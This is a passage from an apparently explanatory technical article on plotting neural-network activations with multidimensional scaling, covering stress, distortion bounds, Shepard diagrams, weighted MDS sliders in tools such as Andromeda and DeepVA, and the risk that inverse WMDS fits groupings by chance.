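where $y_i$ and $z_i$ are the positions of input $i$ in the two plots. The solution comes from the singular value decomposition of a two-by-two matrix, $\sum_i z_i y_i^{\top} = U \Lambda V^{\top}$. The best rotation or reflection is $R = U V^{\top}$, and the best scale is the sum of the diagonal entries of $\Lambda$ divided by $\sum_i \|y_i\|^2$. Dividing the remaining mismatch by $\sum_i \|z_i\|^2$ gives a number between 0, for plots of identical shape, and 1.

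Differences that remain after alignment can still be arbitrary. If the four equidistant images are labelled A, B, C and D, one run of MDS may place them on a square with A opposite C, and another may place A opposite B. Both squares have a raw stress of 0.172, but even the best alignment leaves a mismatch of 0.75 between them. The two plots show different pairs of images as farthest apart, although all the pairs are equally far apart in the data.

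### Why no projection can keep four equal distances

Any method of plotting these points on a plane would distort their distances, not just MDS, because any four distinct points on a plane include three that form an angle of at least 90 degrees. If the four points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, its angles add up to 360 degrees, so at least one is 90 degrees or more. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, the three angles around it add up to 360 degrees, so at least one is 120 degrees or more. If three of the points lie on a line, the middle one forms an angle of 180 degrees.

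Let $a$ and $b$ be the lengths of the two sides that enclose this angle $\gamma$, and let $c$ be the distance between their far ends. By the law of cosines,

$$c^2 = a^2 + b^2 - 2ab\cos\gamma \;\ge\; a^2 + b^2,$$

because the cosine of an angle of 90 degrees or more is never positive. If the shortest of the six distances is $m$, then $c^2 \ge 2m^2$. The longest distance is thus at least $\sqrt{2}$ times the shortest, whether PCA, t-SNE, UMAP or a person with a pencil placed the points. The square reaches this limit exactly, so no other layout makes the distances more nearly equal.

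With more points the limit rises. Suppose a plot contains $n$ points, with a shortest distance $m$ and a longest distance $M$. Draw a disc of radius $m/2$ around each point. The discs do not overlap, and no two places in them are more than $M + m$ apart. Of all shapes with that maximum width, a disc of diameter $M + m$ has the largest area. The small discs together cannot cover more than this, so

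$$n\,\pi\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)^2 \le \pi\left(\frac{M+m}{2}\right)^2, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \frac{M}{m} \ge \sqrt{n} - 1.$$

For 1,000 points on a plane, the largest distance between two points is at least 30.6 times the smallest. Packing the points in a honeycomb pattern inside a disc gives a ratio of about 33, so the bound is nearly tight. Among the 1,000 random Gaussian points in 512 dimensions from the previous section, a typical point's farthest neighbour is about 1.2 times as far away as its nearest. Any two-dimensional plot of those points must turn these small differences into distances that vary by a factor of more than 30.

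The bound forces distortion when a set of points are all roughly the same distance apart, as they tend to be in high-dimensional noise. It forces none when the original distances already vary as much as the bound requires. For example, any number of points scattered over a flat sheet can be plotted on a plane with their distances unchanged.

### What MDS draws when all distances are equal

The best layout that de Leeuw knows of for ten equidistant points has nine on a circle and one in the centre, with a normalised stress of 0.33, about twice that of the square. As the number of points grows, the plot approaches a disc whose radius is $\pi/4$ (about 0.785) times the common distance, according to *Stochastic non-metric MDS for noisy high-dimensional data* (Damrich and Kobak, 2026). The points are densest near the disc's edge, and the normalised stress approaches 0.42. In such a disc, two inputs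 can lie almost on top of each other or up to 1.57 times their true distance apart.

Damrich and Kobak also proved that the disc persists when the distances are only nearly equal. They then generated 5,000 points in three well-separated clusters on a plane and added 1,000 dimensions of random noise. MDS produced nearly the predicted disc, with a stress of 0.40 and only weakly separated clusters, while PCA recovered all three clusters. The same happened with genetic data from 26 human populations, where the stress was 0.41. A round MDS plot with a stress near 0.42 therefore shows that the distances are nearly equal, but the data may still have structure.

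### How many dimensions would be enough

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss published in 1984, gives a number of dimensions that always suffices for nearly faithful distances. In a common version, $n$ points in a space of any dimension have a linear projection to $k$ dimensions that changes no squared distance by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$, provided that

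$$k \ge \frac{4 \ln n}{\varepsilon^2/2 - \varepsilon^3/3}.$$

For 1,000 points and a tolerance of 50%, the formula gives 332 dimensions, which is enough to keep every distance between 0.71 and 1.22 times its true value. For a tolerance of 10%, it gives 5,921 dimensions. The pooled layer of ResNet-18 has only 512, so the lemma doesn't guarantee any reduction for that layer at that tolerance.

These numbers are worst-case guarantees, and many sets of points need fewer dimensions. The required number grows only with the logarithm of $n$ and does not depend on the layer's dimension. But the lemma does not support reducing to two dimensions, and the disc-packing bound rules this out for nearly equidistant points.

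### Checking a plot with a Shepard diagram

An analyst cannot tell from a single stress value which distances are wrong. A Shepard diagram is a second scatterplot with one dot for every pair of inputs. Its horizontal axis shows the pair's distance in the full space, and its vertical axis shows their distance in the two-dimensional plot. A plot of 1,000 images has 499,500 pairs, so the analyst may draw only a sample of them.

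If the projection preserves all distances up to scale, the dots lie on a straight line through the origin. Dots far below the line are pairs that the plot draws too close together, and dots far above it are pairs drawn too far apart. For the best square, all six dots lie at a horizontal position of 1, with four at a height of 0.854 and two at 1.207. A tall, narrow column like this appears when the plot spreads out distances that were nearly equal. Analysts sometimes summarise the diagram by its rank correlation, known as Shepard goodness, because enlarging the plot stretches the diagram vertically but does not change the order of the dots.

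Non-metric MDS uses this order directly, by fitting the plot to the ranking of the distances and letting their sizes change. After each round of SMACOF, it fits the non-decreasing curve closest to the dots in the Shepard diagram, then uses the curve's heights as the new target distances. Damrich and Kobak measured how well the plots kept the order of distances. For each input, they drew one other input from the nearer half of the data and one from the farther half, and checked whether the plot also put the first one closer. On the noisy clusters, ordinary MDS did so 83% of the time and non-metric MDS 92%. On the genetic data, the figures were 86% and 96%.

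The improvement comes with a distortion. In the noisy clusters, non-metric MDS stretched nearly identical distances over a range from 0 to 2. The resulting plot shows which inputs are farther apart but greatly exaggerates how much farther. An analyst can see the exaggeration only in the Shepard diagram.

### Exact distances from one chosen point

A plane can show all the distances from a single point exactly, which is useful when a question concerns only one input, such as which images lie nearest to a teapot that the network mistook for a mug. The free R package focusedMDS draws such plots. It puts the chosen point in the centre and each remaining point on a circle whose radius is that point's full-space distance from the centre. Working outwards, it picks the angle for each point that minimises the stress between that point and those already in place.

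For the four equidistant images, this puts one in the centre and three on a circle of radius 1. The second and third can be placed 60 degrees apart on the circle, so that they are exactly 1 apart, but the fourth cannot then be at distance 1 from both of them. At the best angle, it is about 0.65 from one and 1.51 from the other. The raw stress is 0.381, more than double that of the square, and all of it comes from the fourth image.

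The distances from the centre are reliable, but two points that lie side by side on the rim may be far apart in the full space. To check, the analyst can double-click either point, and the program redraws the plot with that point in the centre. The package works well with up to about 1,000 points.

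## Weighting the dimensions of a layer by hand

A plot centred on one image changes which distances MDS draws exactly. An analyst can also change the distances before MDS draws them, by giving some dimensions of a layer more weight than others. The new plot shows how the inputs compare on the dimensions the analyst chose. It may also have much lower stress, simply because it leaves out most of the data.

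### One slider per dimension

Weighted multidimensional scaling (WMDS) is MDS applied to the weighted distance. Virginia Tech's *Andromeda* is an interactive program for WMDS that anyone can run as a computational notebook. As Wang, Wenskovitch and colleagues explain in *Bridging cognitive gaps between user and model in interactive dimension reduction* (2021), it looks for the positions that minimise

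$$S_w = \sum_{i<j} \left(\delta_{ij} - d^{\,w}_{ij}\right)^2.$$

This is the raw stress from the previous section, with the weighted distance $d^{\,w}_{ij}$ in place of the full-space distance. Andromeda shows one slider per dimension beside the plot. When the user drags a slider, the program changes that dimension's weight $w_k$, recomputes all the distances and runs MDS again. Hovering over a point displays its values on the sliders.

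WMDS needs no new algorithm, because each term of the squared weighted distance is an ordinary squared difference between stretched values:

$$w_k\,(x_{ik} - x_{jk})^2 = \left(\sqrt{w_k}\,x_{ik} - \sqrt{w_k}\,x_{jk}\right)^2.$$

An analyst can therefore multiply every value in dimension $k$ by $\sqrt{w_k}$ and give the result to any ordinary MDS program. The previous section's points about distances that cannot fit on a plane also apply to the rescaled data.

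Only the ratios between weights affect the shape of the plot. Multiplying all the weights by 4 doubles every weighted distance, so MDS draws the same plot at twice the size.

*Explainable interactive projections of images* (Han, Faust and colleagues, 2023) adapts Andromeda to the 512 pooled dimensions of ResNet-18, but multiplies each dimension by $w_k$ instead of $\sqrt{w_k}$ before computing distances. The effective weight is therefore $w_k^2$. A dimension with ten times the weight of another counts a hundred times as much in the squared distance, compared with ten times as much in Andromeda. Anyone copying weights from this program to Andromeda must first square them, and anyone copying weights the other way must take their square roots.

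The effect of a slider also depends on the scale of its dimension. Dimension $k$ contributes a share of

$$\frac{w_k\,\sigma_k^2}{\sum_{m} w_m\,\sigma_m^2}$$

to the expected squared distance, where $\sigma_k$ is its standard deviation. In the earlier example of a layer with one dominant dimension, setting all 768 sliders to 1 would give that dimension 72% of the total. *DeepVA* (2020), which describes another Virginia Tech system based on Andromeda, normalises the activations before computing distances. If each dimension has the same variance after that step, equal weights give equal shares.

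### Other methods with similar names

Several other methods also combine MDS with weights, and some have the same name. The Python package rsatoolbox, for instance, has a class called `Weighted_MDS` whose weights belong to pairs of points. For 1,000 images it takes a symmetric table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights $v_{ij}$, whatever the number of dimensions, and minimises

$$\sum_{i<j} v_{ij}\,(\delta_{ij} - d_{ij})^2.$$

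These weights change how much each error counts, not the target distances. If one of the six pairs among the previous section's four equidistant images gets a weight of 0 and the others a weight of 1, MDS can place the images at the corners of two equilateral triangles that share a side. Five distances are then exactly 1 and the sixth is $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73. The stress is zero because the only wrong distance has a weight of 0.

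Interactive tools have offered both kinds of weighting. X/GGvis let users change the weights of the dissimilarities in the stress function, and iPCA let them change the weights of data dimensions before a PCA, according to *A Visual Interaction Framework for Dimensionality Reduction Based Data Exploration* (Cavallo and Demiralp, 2018).

In weighted Euclidean biplots, the analyst supplies distances computed by some other measure, and the program finds the dimension weights for which the weighted Euclidean distance best approximates them. These weights describe the other measure, whereas analysts set sliders according to what they want to see.

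INDSCAL, which Carroll and Chang introduced in 1970, starts from several people's judgements of how different the same objects are. It draws a single layout of the objects for everyone and gives each person a weight for each axis of that layout. For a set of colours, one person might have a high weight on an axis for hue and another on an axis for brightness. These weights apply to the few axes of the layout, not to the dimensions of the original data. They also fix the directions of the axes, which ordinary MDS leaves arbitrary.

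Dimension weights work with any projection that starts from distances. *Interactive Dimensionality Reduction for Visual Analytics* (Díaz, Cuadrado and colleagues, 2014) applied them to SNE, the predecessor of t-SNE. The program draws each intermediate step, so the points move smoothly to new positions when the user changes a weight. The points that move farthest tend to be those whose values in that dimension differ most from those of the other points.

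### Zero stress with most of the data hidden

Each of the four equidistant images has a value of $1/\sqrt{2}$ in its own dimension and 0 in all the others. The squared weighted distance between images $i$ and $j$ is therefore $(w_i + w_j)/2$. With all weights at 1, the best MDS plot is the square from the previous section.

Suppose an analyst sets the first weight to 1 and the others to 0. The first image is then $\sqrt{1/2}$, or about 0.707, away from each of the other three. Those three differ only in dimensions with zero weight, so the distances between them are 0. MDS draws the first image by itself and the other three at a single point. This matches all six weighted distances exactly, so the stress is zero.

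The score is perfect because stress compares the plot with the weighted distances. Measured against the unweighted distances, the plot's scale-normalised stress is 0.5, much worse than the square's 0.029, because three of the six plotted distances are 0 when they should be 1.

The same thing happens with any data. If only dimension $k$ has a weight above zero, the weighted distance is

$$d^{\,w}_{ij} = \sqrt{w_k}\,|x_{ik} - x_{jk}|,$$

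and placing each input at $\sqrt{w_k}\,x_{ik}$ along a line reproduces it exactly. If two dimensions have weights above zero, an ordinary scatterplot of those two dimensions, stretched by the square roots of their weights, also has zero stress. The pooled layer of ResNet-18 offers 512 plots of the first kind and 130,816 pairs of dimensions for the second. All of them can reach zero stress, including those whose dimensions have nothing to do with the analyst's question.

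Low stress is therefore a poor reason to prefer one set of weights to another. If all 512 dimensions have equal variance, a plot of one dimension omits 99.8% of the expected squared distance. An analyst can detect this omission by computing the stress against both the weighted and the unweighted distances. The first value measures how well MDS reproduced the weighted distances, and the second measures how far the plot departs from the layer as a whole.

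### How far a slider has to move

With hundreds of dimensions, moving one slider slightly changes little. Suppose all 512 dimensions have a variance of 1, one of them has weight $w$, and the others keep a weight of 1. The weighted dimension's share of the expected squared distance is $w/(w + 511)$, which is about 2% at a weight of 10.

As with the dominant dimensions of transformers, the variation between pairs matters more for a plot than the average does. If the dimensions are independent and their values follow a bell curve, the weighted dimension's share of the variance in squared distance is

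$$\frac{w^2}{w^2 + 511}.$$

| Weight of one dimension | Share of expected squared distance | Share of variance in squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 1.9% | 16% |
| 23 | 4.3% | 51% |
| 100 | 16% | 95% |

At a weight of 23, this dimension explains about half of the variation in squared distance between pairs, though it contributes only 4% of the average squared distance. Han and colleagues' program squares its settings, so a setting of about 4.8 would be enough there. Correlations between the other dimensions would raise these thresholds, because dimensions that vary together make squared distances vary more from pair to pair. An analyst who wants to see one dimension alone can avoid the problem by setting all the other weights to zero.

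### Testing single dimensions of ResNet-18

*DeepVA* uses sliders to find out what individual dimensions of ResNet-18's pooled layer respond to. The images come from STL10, a set of 96-by-96-pixel photographs in ten classes. One test uses 50 images of deer and 50 of birds, chosen with similar backgrounds so that the scenery would not distinguish the two classes.

To choose which of the 512 sliders to move, the researchers first dragged six images into new positions. The program responded by raising the weights of at least three dimensions (10, 391 and 511), using a method the next section explains. The researchers then moved these three sliders by hand. Dimension 10 separated the deer from the other images, and when they set its weight to the maximum, the images formed a line ordered by what they called the concept "deer".

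They linked dimension 244 to antlers in the same way, using 50 images of deer with antlers and 50 without. When they raised its weight, the deer images lined up by how much antler they showed. They also linked dimension 184 to green ground, using 50 images of green ground and 50 of sky or sea.

The straight line alone is no evidence of a link, because any dimension lines up the images once its weight is large enough. The evidence comes from their order along the line. For dimension 244, *DeepVA* shows the nine deer with the highest values and the nine with the lowest, and concludes that high values imply antlers. If all nine in the first group have antlers and none in the second do, chance is an unlikely explanation. For a dimension unrelated to antlers, the probability of this result is

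$$\frac{\binom{50}{9}}{\binom{100}{9}} \times \frac{\binom{50}{9}}{\binom{91}{9}} \approx 0.0013 \times 0.0032 \approx 0.000004.$$

Even with 512 unrelated dimensions to choose from, the chance that at least one would produce this result is about 0.2%. But these 18 images are the extremes, and antlers could be much harder to predict for the 82 images in between. The researchers also judged the separation by eye.

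The tests also don't show what else raises these dimensions. Dimension 10 might respond to deer, to brown fur or to any animal with four legs, and a comparison with birds doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. STL10 also contains horses, dogs and cats, so sorting images of all ten classes by their values in dimension 10 would be a stronger test. Dimension 244 might respond to bare branches as well as antlers. All 100 images in its test were of deer, so the test provides little evidence about how it responds to photographs of other things.

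For deer, at least, more than one dimension is probably involved, although *DeepVA* describes the three concepts as mapping directly to single features. The plot with equal weights already showed a clear boundary between the deer and the birds, so many dimensions must have contributed to the separation, and dimension 10 was one that could produce it alone. The numbers 10, 184 and 244 are also specific to one trained copy of ResNet-18. Another copy could hold the same dimensions in a different order, so its dimension 244 could respond to something different.

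### Concepts that no slider can isolate

A concept may depend on a combination of dimensions, and sliders cannot isolate some combinations. Suppose three images have identical activation vectors except in two dimensions, where their values are $(1, 1)$, $(2, 2)$ and $(2, 0)$. If the concept of interest corresponds to the sum of the two values, the sums are 2, 4 and 2, so the analyst wants a plot that puts the first and third images together and the second far away.

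The second image differs from the first by $(1, 1)$, and the third differs from the first by $(1, -1)$. Their squared weighted distances from the first image are

$$w_1 \cdot 1^2 + w_2 \cdot 1^2 = w_1 + w_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad w_1 \cdot 1^2 + w_2 \cdot (-1)^2 = w_1 + w_2.$$

The second and third images are equally far from the first for every choice of weights. The analyst can reduce the third image's distance to zero only by setting both weights to zero, which also reduces the second image's distance to zero. Squaring removes the sign of each difference, so no set of dimension weights can distinguish two dimensions that rise together from two that move in opposite directions. Summing weighted absolute differences instead of squares has the same problem.

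A more general distance solves it. Díaz and colleagues start from a formula with a weight $\omega_{rs}$ for every pair of dimensions, and then restrict it to one weight per dimension so that users can control it. If two images differ by $a$ in the first dimension and by $b$ in the second, their squared distance under the general formula is

$$\omega_{11}\,a^2 + 2\,\omega_{12}\,ab + \omega_{22}\,b^2.$$

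The middle term keeps the signs of $a$ and $b$. With all three weights at $1/2$, the formula equals $(a+b)^2/2$, which gives 2 for the difference $(1, 1)$ and 0 for $(1, -1)$. These weights give the analyst the desired plot, but a layer of 512 dimensions would need 131,328 weights, too many to set by hand.

Another solution is to rotate the data before weighting the dimensions. The analyst can replace the two dimensions with their sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$, which leaves all unweighted distances unchanged and gives the sum its own slider. However, the analyst must already know the right direction, for example from a linear probe trained on labelled images. The slider can show how inputs compare on a known concept, but it does not help find an unknown one.

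The problem grows as a concept spreads over more dimensions. Suppose it is the sum of $m$ independent dimensions with equal variance and bell-curve values. For any weights on these dimensions, the correlation between the squared weighted distance and the squared difference in the concept is

$$\frac{\sum_k w_k}{m\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

Equal weights give the best possible correlation, which is 0.71 for a sum of two dimensions, 0.2 for 25 and 0.1 for 100.

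In a trained network the dimensions may not be independent. If deer raise 25 dimensions together, most large differences between deer and birds have the same sign in all 25, and differences with opposite signs, such as $(1, -1)$, are rare. Raising all 25 weights would then separate deer from birds well. Sliders fail when same-sign and opposite-sign differences are both common, but only one kind matters to the analyst.

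The type of layer also affects how likely a concept is to follow a single dimension. ReLU acts on each unit separately, which gives the individual dimensions of ResNet-18's pooled layer a special role, though a concept may still not follow any one of them. There is less reason to expect a concept to follow one dimension of a transformer's running activation vector, because later parameters can compensate for a rotation of that vector (see the second section).

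### Sliders without names

Sliders work best when the user knows what each dimension measures. Díaz and colleagues demonstrated their sliders on an electric motor with two kinds of fault. For each of five signals, three of vibration and two of current, they computed the energy at 25 Hz and at 100 Hz, which gave ten named dimensions. An off-centre rotor causes vibration near 25 Hz, and an electrical imbalance causes vibration at 100 Hz. An engineer looking for electrical faults can start with all weights at zero and raise the weight for vibration at 100 Hz. As the weight increases, the recordings of that fault gradually form a separate cluster.

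The 512 dimensions of ResNet-18's pooled layer have numbers instead of names. Han and colleagues point out that raising a dimension's weight makes it more important in the plot but doesn't help the user understand what it represents. The user has to guess from which images move. At 20 seconds each, trying all 512 sliders would take nearly three hours, and trying every pair would take about 30 days without a break.

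Users have trouble even when the dimensions have names. The dissertation *Designing and Evaluating Object-Level Interaction to Support Human-Model Communication in Data Analysis* (2016), which presents Andromeda, notes that adjusting parameters can be difficult for people who don't know the underlying algorithm well. Wang and colleagues found that Andromeda's users often tried to match data dimensions to the horizontal and vertical axes of the plot. Cavallo and Demiralp report that users of such plots frequently ask what the axes mean.

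The axes of a WMDS plot are as arbitrary as those of any MDS plot. When one dimension has nearly all the weight, the points spread out along a line according to their values in that dimension, but the line may run in any direction and high values may lie at either end. Díaz and colleagues make the direction clear by colouring and sizing each point according to its value in a dimension the user selects.

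Cavallo and Demiralp solve this by drawing a path, called a proline, for one point and one dimension. The program varies the point's value in that dimension across the range found in the data, holds its other values fixed, and traces where the projection would place it. This requires a projection that can quickly add a new point to an existing plot. They used PCA and autoencoders, which are neural networks that compress and reconstruct data. A proline for dimension 244 would show how the dimension affects a deer's position in the plot, but not that the dimension is related to antlers.

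Han and colleagues relate the weights to visible parts of the photographs by drawing saliency maps, which brighten the parts of an image that matter most to the plot. Their program multiplies each of the 512 grids from the last convolutional layer by the weight of its dimension and averages the results into one grid. It enlarges this grid to match the averaged grid of the previous layer, multiplies the two point by point, and repeats this layer by layer back to the input image. In one test, the program had learned weights that separated photographs containing people from those containing only animals. In photographs of people with horses, the new weights made the maps emphasise the people more.

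These maps show where a feature is but not what it is. A bright patch on a deer's head could come from its antlers, its ears or the outline of the head against the sky. The program applies the weights only at the last convolutional layer. In the earlier layers, it averages all the filters, including those that contribute little to the dimensions with high weights.

To examine a single dimension, an analyst can skip the projection and sort the images by their values on it, as *DeepVA* does with its two rows of deer. Sorting works for thousands of images and gives the same order as a plot of that dimension, but the analyst still has to choose one of 512 dimensions first. For features this hard to understand, *DeepVA* favors letting users move the images and having the program work out the weights.

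## Learning the weights from points the analyst moves

In inverse WMDS, an analyst drags a few images to where they belong, and the program works out the weights. The analyst doesn't have to guess which of 512 sliders to move or know what any dimension measures. But the program has so many weights to adjust that it can often produce the requested grouping even if the layer doesn't represent it.

### From moved points to new weights

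The analyst starts with a WMDS plot, usually with equal weights, drags some of the points to new positions and clicks a button. If $M$ is the set of moved points, the program measures the new plotted distance $\delta^*_{ij}$ between every pair of points in $M$. It then looks for the dimension weights that best reproduce these distances:

$$\min_{w \ge 0} \sum_{\substack{i<j \\ i,j \in M}} \left(\delta^*_{ij} - d^{\,w}_{ij}\right)^2.$$

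Ordinary WMDS uses fixed weights to find positions for the points. Inverse WMDS does the reverse, using the fixed positions of the moved points to find weights. The program by Han and colleagues then rescales the weights to add up to 1, runs ordinary WMDS with them, and redraws every point, so even the moved points can end up somewhere other than where the analyst put them.

Suppose a layer has one dimension that responds to deer and one that responds to trees. Four images have the values $(1, 1)$ for a deer among trees, $(1, 0)$ for a deer in a meadow, $(0, 1)$ for a bird among trees and $(0, 0)$ for a bird in a meadow. With both weights at 1, MDS draws them as a square. The analyst drags the two deer together and the two birds together, which turns the square into a rectangle 1 wide and 0.2 high. Weights of 1 for deer and 0.04 for trees exactly reproduce all six pairwise distances in the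 new layout. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are about 0.96 and 0.04.

A fifth image, which the analyst did not move, shows a deer in dense forest and has the values $(0.9, 3)$. With both weights at 1, it was 2.0 away from the deer among trees and 2.2 away from the bird among trees. With the new weights, these distances are 0.40 and 0.97, so the redrawn plot places the fifth image with the deer.

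With Andromeda's formula for the weighted distance, this search has no false minima like those that can trap SMACOF. Each squared weighted distance is a sum of the weights, each multiplied by a fixed number. This makes the objective a convex function of the weights, so every local minimum is also a global minimum.

The overall size of the moved arrangement has no effect on the ratios between the fitted weights. For any given ratios, the program can match the size by multiplying all the weights by a common factor. The remaining error is

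$$(1 - c^2)\sum_{i<j} (\delta^*_{ij})^2, \qquad c = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \delta^*_{ij}\, d^{\,w}_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j} (\delta^*_{ij})^2 \, \sum_{i<j} (d^{\,w}_{ij})^2}},$$

and $c$ stays the same if someone enlarges or shrinks the arrangement. Han and colleagues divide the squared error by the sum of the squared weighted distances. With the best common factor, their objective depends only on $1 - c^2$, so it favours distances in the same proportions.

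### Clusters that Andromeda's users could not make

This insensitivity to size confused people who used Andromeda. If a user drags three points together so that all three distances shrink by half, $c$ does not change, so the program does not favor weights that bring the points closer. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who grouped a German shepherd, an otter and a dolphin, after which the redrawn plot spread them out again. Two points have only one distance between them, and any weights can reproduce it after rescaling, as long as the points differ in a weighted dimension. The original Andromeda therefore required at least three points.

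Wang and colleagues changed the program to detect when all the distances shrink or all grow. When it does, it picks three unmoved points at random and adds the plotted distances among them to the fit, so that the cluster has to be small by comparison. In simulations, the revised program made tighter clusters than the original. However, the results depended heavily on which three points it picked, and the researchers found no reliable rule for picking good ones.

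They suggest running the program several times and keeping the best cluster. For a cluster of three in their set of 49 animals, there are 15,180 possible sets of three unmoved points. Keeping the best of many runs makes the cluster the analyst wants more likely to appear by chance, so the analyst would need other evidence that it is real.

Users also misjudged which points the program uses. Someone who drags a zebra away from a giraffe and towards a rabbit probably means to compare the zebra with both animals, but Andromeda ignores them unless the user also selects them. Wang and colleagues designed an interface that greys out the points the program will ignore and draws lines between those it will use. In a test with 69 students from a data science course, 33 used the original interface and 36 used the new one.

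| Task | Correct with original interface | Correct with new interface |
|---|---|---|
| Make three clusters of two animals | 54.5% | 80.5% |
| Name the points the program will use | 60.0% | 85.3% |
| Make one cluster of three animals | 56.3% | 81.3% |

The students had already studied dimension reduction and received a short introduction to Andromeda, but over 40% of those with the original interface still failed to give the program the instruction the task required. In such cases the program still returns weights, but it computes them for a different question from the one the user had in mind.

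### Nine tests with three kinds of feature

*DeepVA* examines whether inverse WMDS works better with a network's activations than with simpler descriptions of an image. It compares three kinds of features, each with 512 dimensions: activations from the pooled layer of ResNet-18, colour histograms (which record how much of each colour an image contains), and SIFT features (which describe small local patterns such as corners and textures).

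The researchers tried each kind on the three concepts from the previous section (green ground, deer and antlers), with 100 images per concept. They dragged the images themselves and stopped when the remaining images looked well organised or when they gave up. They counted how often they moved an image or a slider.

| Features | Green ground | Deer | Antlers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 activations | Completed | Completed | Completed |
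| SIFT | Mostly completed, over 30 moves | Mostly completed, over 30 moves | Failed |
| Colour histogram | Completed | Failed | Failed |

With each kind of feature, the researchers first dragged three deer to one corner and three other images to the opposite side. With the ResNet-18 activations, the plot then showed a cluster of deer and a cluster of birds. With SIFT, some birds in trees remained among the deer, and separating them took many more moves. With the colour histogram, moving six more images made the plot worse.

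The program had 512 weights to adjust in every test, but it never grouped the remaining deer by colour, however many images the analyst dragged. Having many weights is therefore not enough to arrange images that the analyst hasn't moved.

The success with ResNet-18 is harder to interpret, because deer and birds already had a clear boundary between them in the starting plot. Much of the final separation may not come from the learned weights. To measure what the weights added, the researchers could have compared how well the 94 unmoved images separated before and after the fit. They also ran each test themselves, knew which features they expected to do best, and decided by eye when a test was complete, so someone with no stake in the result might have stopped earlier or later.

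### A simulated analyst and 300 animals

Han and colleagues simulated the analyst with a program and scored the results instead of judging them by eye. They used 300 photographs, 60 each of horses, geese, eagles, sharks and snakes. The program picked the same number of images at random from each class and set the target distance between two images to 0 if they were in the same class and $\sqrt{2}$ if they were not. The system then fitted the weights to these targets and redrew the plot of all 300 images.

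The score is based on the silhouette. For each image, let $a$ be its average plotted distance to the other images in its class and $b$ its average plotted distance to the nearest other class. The silhouette of the image is

$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)},$$

and the silhouette of the plot is the average over all images. Han and colleagues wanted groups that are distinct but not tightly packed, so they aimed for a value of 0.5, which an image reaches when $b$ is twice $a$. They doubled the silhouette to make the ideal score 1.

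The score rose as the simulated analyst moved more images, but the gains became marginal after about five to ten per class. One plot with five moved images per class scored 0.91. Only 25 of its 300 images were used to fit the weights, so the score mostly reflects the other 275. This makes it much better evidence than the score of a plot where the analyst moved most of the images.

Two features of the simulation probably made the task easier than it would be in practice. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include geese, eagles, sharks and several kinds of snake, so ResNet-18 had learned to tell most of these animals apart before anyone adjusted a weight. The simulated analyst also set all five classes $\sqrt{2}$ apart, which no person could do by dragging points on a plane. The third section showed that even four images cannot all be equidistant there. A real user would have to place some classes closer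 together than others, and the program would treat the difference as meaningful.

Han and colleagues also used the method on 60 photos of edamame pods. When they dragged some of the photos into groups by maturity, the program took about 25 seconds to redraw the plot, which then showed three main clusters: diseased pods, pods ready to harvest and pods past their best harvest time. When they grouped the photos by number of seeds instead, the pods formed a rough sequence from one seed to three, with two of the three-seed pods near the two-seed ones.

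To find out why, the researchers examined the saliency maps of the two misplaced pods, which either emphasised a disease spot or lacked the obvious outline of three seeds. In another test, they dragged images of three animals with open mouths away from images of three with closed mouths. Afterwards, the map of an open-mouthed snake emphasised its mouth more, and the map of an open-mouthed shark emphasised its body less.

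These maps plausibly show which features the weights emphasize, and the small changes in the maps for a shark and a snake with closed mouths fit that explanation. But a person looking for a mouth may notice changes near it more readily than changes elsewhere. Maps for an arbitrary grouping of the same six animals would have shown how much emphasis on mouths to expect by chance.

### Groupings that fit by chance

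Moving $m$ images gives the program $m(m-1)/2$ distances to reproduce. Six moved images give 15 distances, and 25 give 300. For a layer of 512 dimensions, the distances outnumber the weights only if the analyst moves at least 33 images, which give 528 distances.

If weights could be negative, 15 distances would almost never rule out a grouping, because 15 equations with 512 unknowns usually have infinitely many solutions. Requiring weights to be zero or positive makes exact fits much rarer. For example, if the analyst puts two images on the same spot, an exact fit requires a weight of zero for every dimension in which they differ. But the analyst can see the grouping on the plot without an exact fit, and an approximate fit is often easy to find.

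Suppose the analyst splits six images into two groups of three for a reason that has nothing to do with the network. If the images are ranked by their values in any one dimension, the first group is equally likely to occupy any of the 20 possible sets of three ranks. In two of these sets, the groups don't overlap, because the first group has either the three lowest values or the three highest. Each dimension therefore has a 10% probability of separating the groups, and about 51 of the 512 dimensions should do so by chance. The program can produce the grouping by raising the weights of some of these dimensions.

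| Images moved, in two equal groups | Distances to fit | Chance that an unrelated dimension separates the groups | Expected number among 512 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 10% | 51 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.8% | 4 |
| 16 | 120 | 0.016% | 0.08 |
| 20 | 190 | 0.001% | 0.006 |

Moving more images makes it unlikely that any single dimension will separate them by chance, but many dimensions together still can. Suppose 16 images fall into two arbitrary groups of eight, and the 512 dimensions are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1. By chance, the two groups have slightly different averages in every dimension. If the 51 dimensions with the largest differences get a weight of 1 and the others get 0, the centres of the two groups are about 7.5 apart. Along the line between the centres, each group spreads only about 1 to either side of its centre. A PCA plot of the 16 images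 would show two separate clusters.

The analyst could see the problem by looking at the images they did not move. Those images did not influence the choice of the 51 dimensions, so they would gather near the middle of the gap between the two clusters instead of joining either one.

The fitted weights are also poor evidence of which dimensions represent a concept. After a fit to six images, the analyst could set at least 497 of the 512 weights to zero, adjust the rest and get the same 15 weighted distances between those images. This follows from a theorem by Carathéodory.

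In the example with deer and trees, a third dimension for brown colour might also be 1 for both deer and 0 for both birds. Shifting the weight from the deer dimension to the brown one would fit the four moved images equally well, but a brown bird that the analyst had not moved would then appear among the deer. Two dimensions rarely match exactly in real data, but if they nearly match, a small change in where the analyst drops an image can shift the weight from one to the other.

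### Checking with unmoved images and shuffled groups

An analyst can check whether the learned weights reflect more than chance by testing them on labelled images that nobody moved. For each one, the analyst finds the nearest moved image by weighted distance and checks whether it belongs to the same group. The share of correct matches should be higher than with equal weights. If it isn't, the learned weights haven't improved the matching, even if the plot looks better. The test uses weighted distances instead of plotted ones so that MDS errors don't affect the result.

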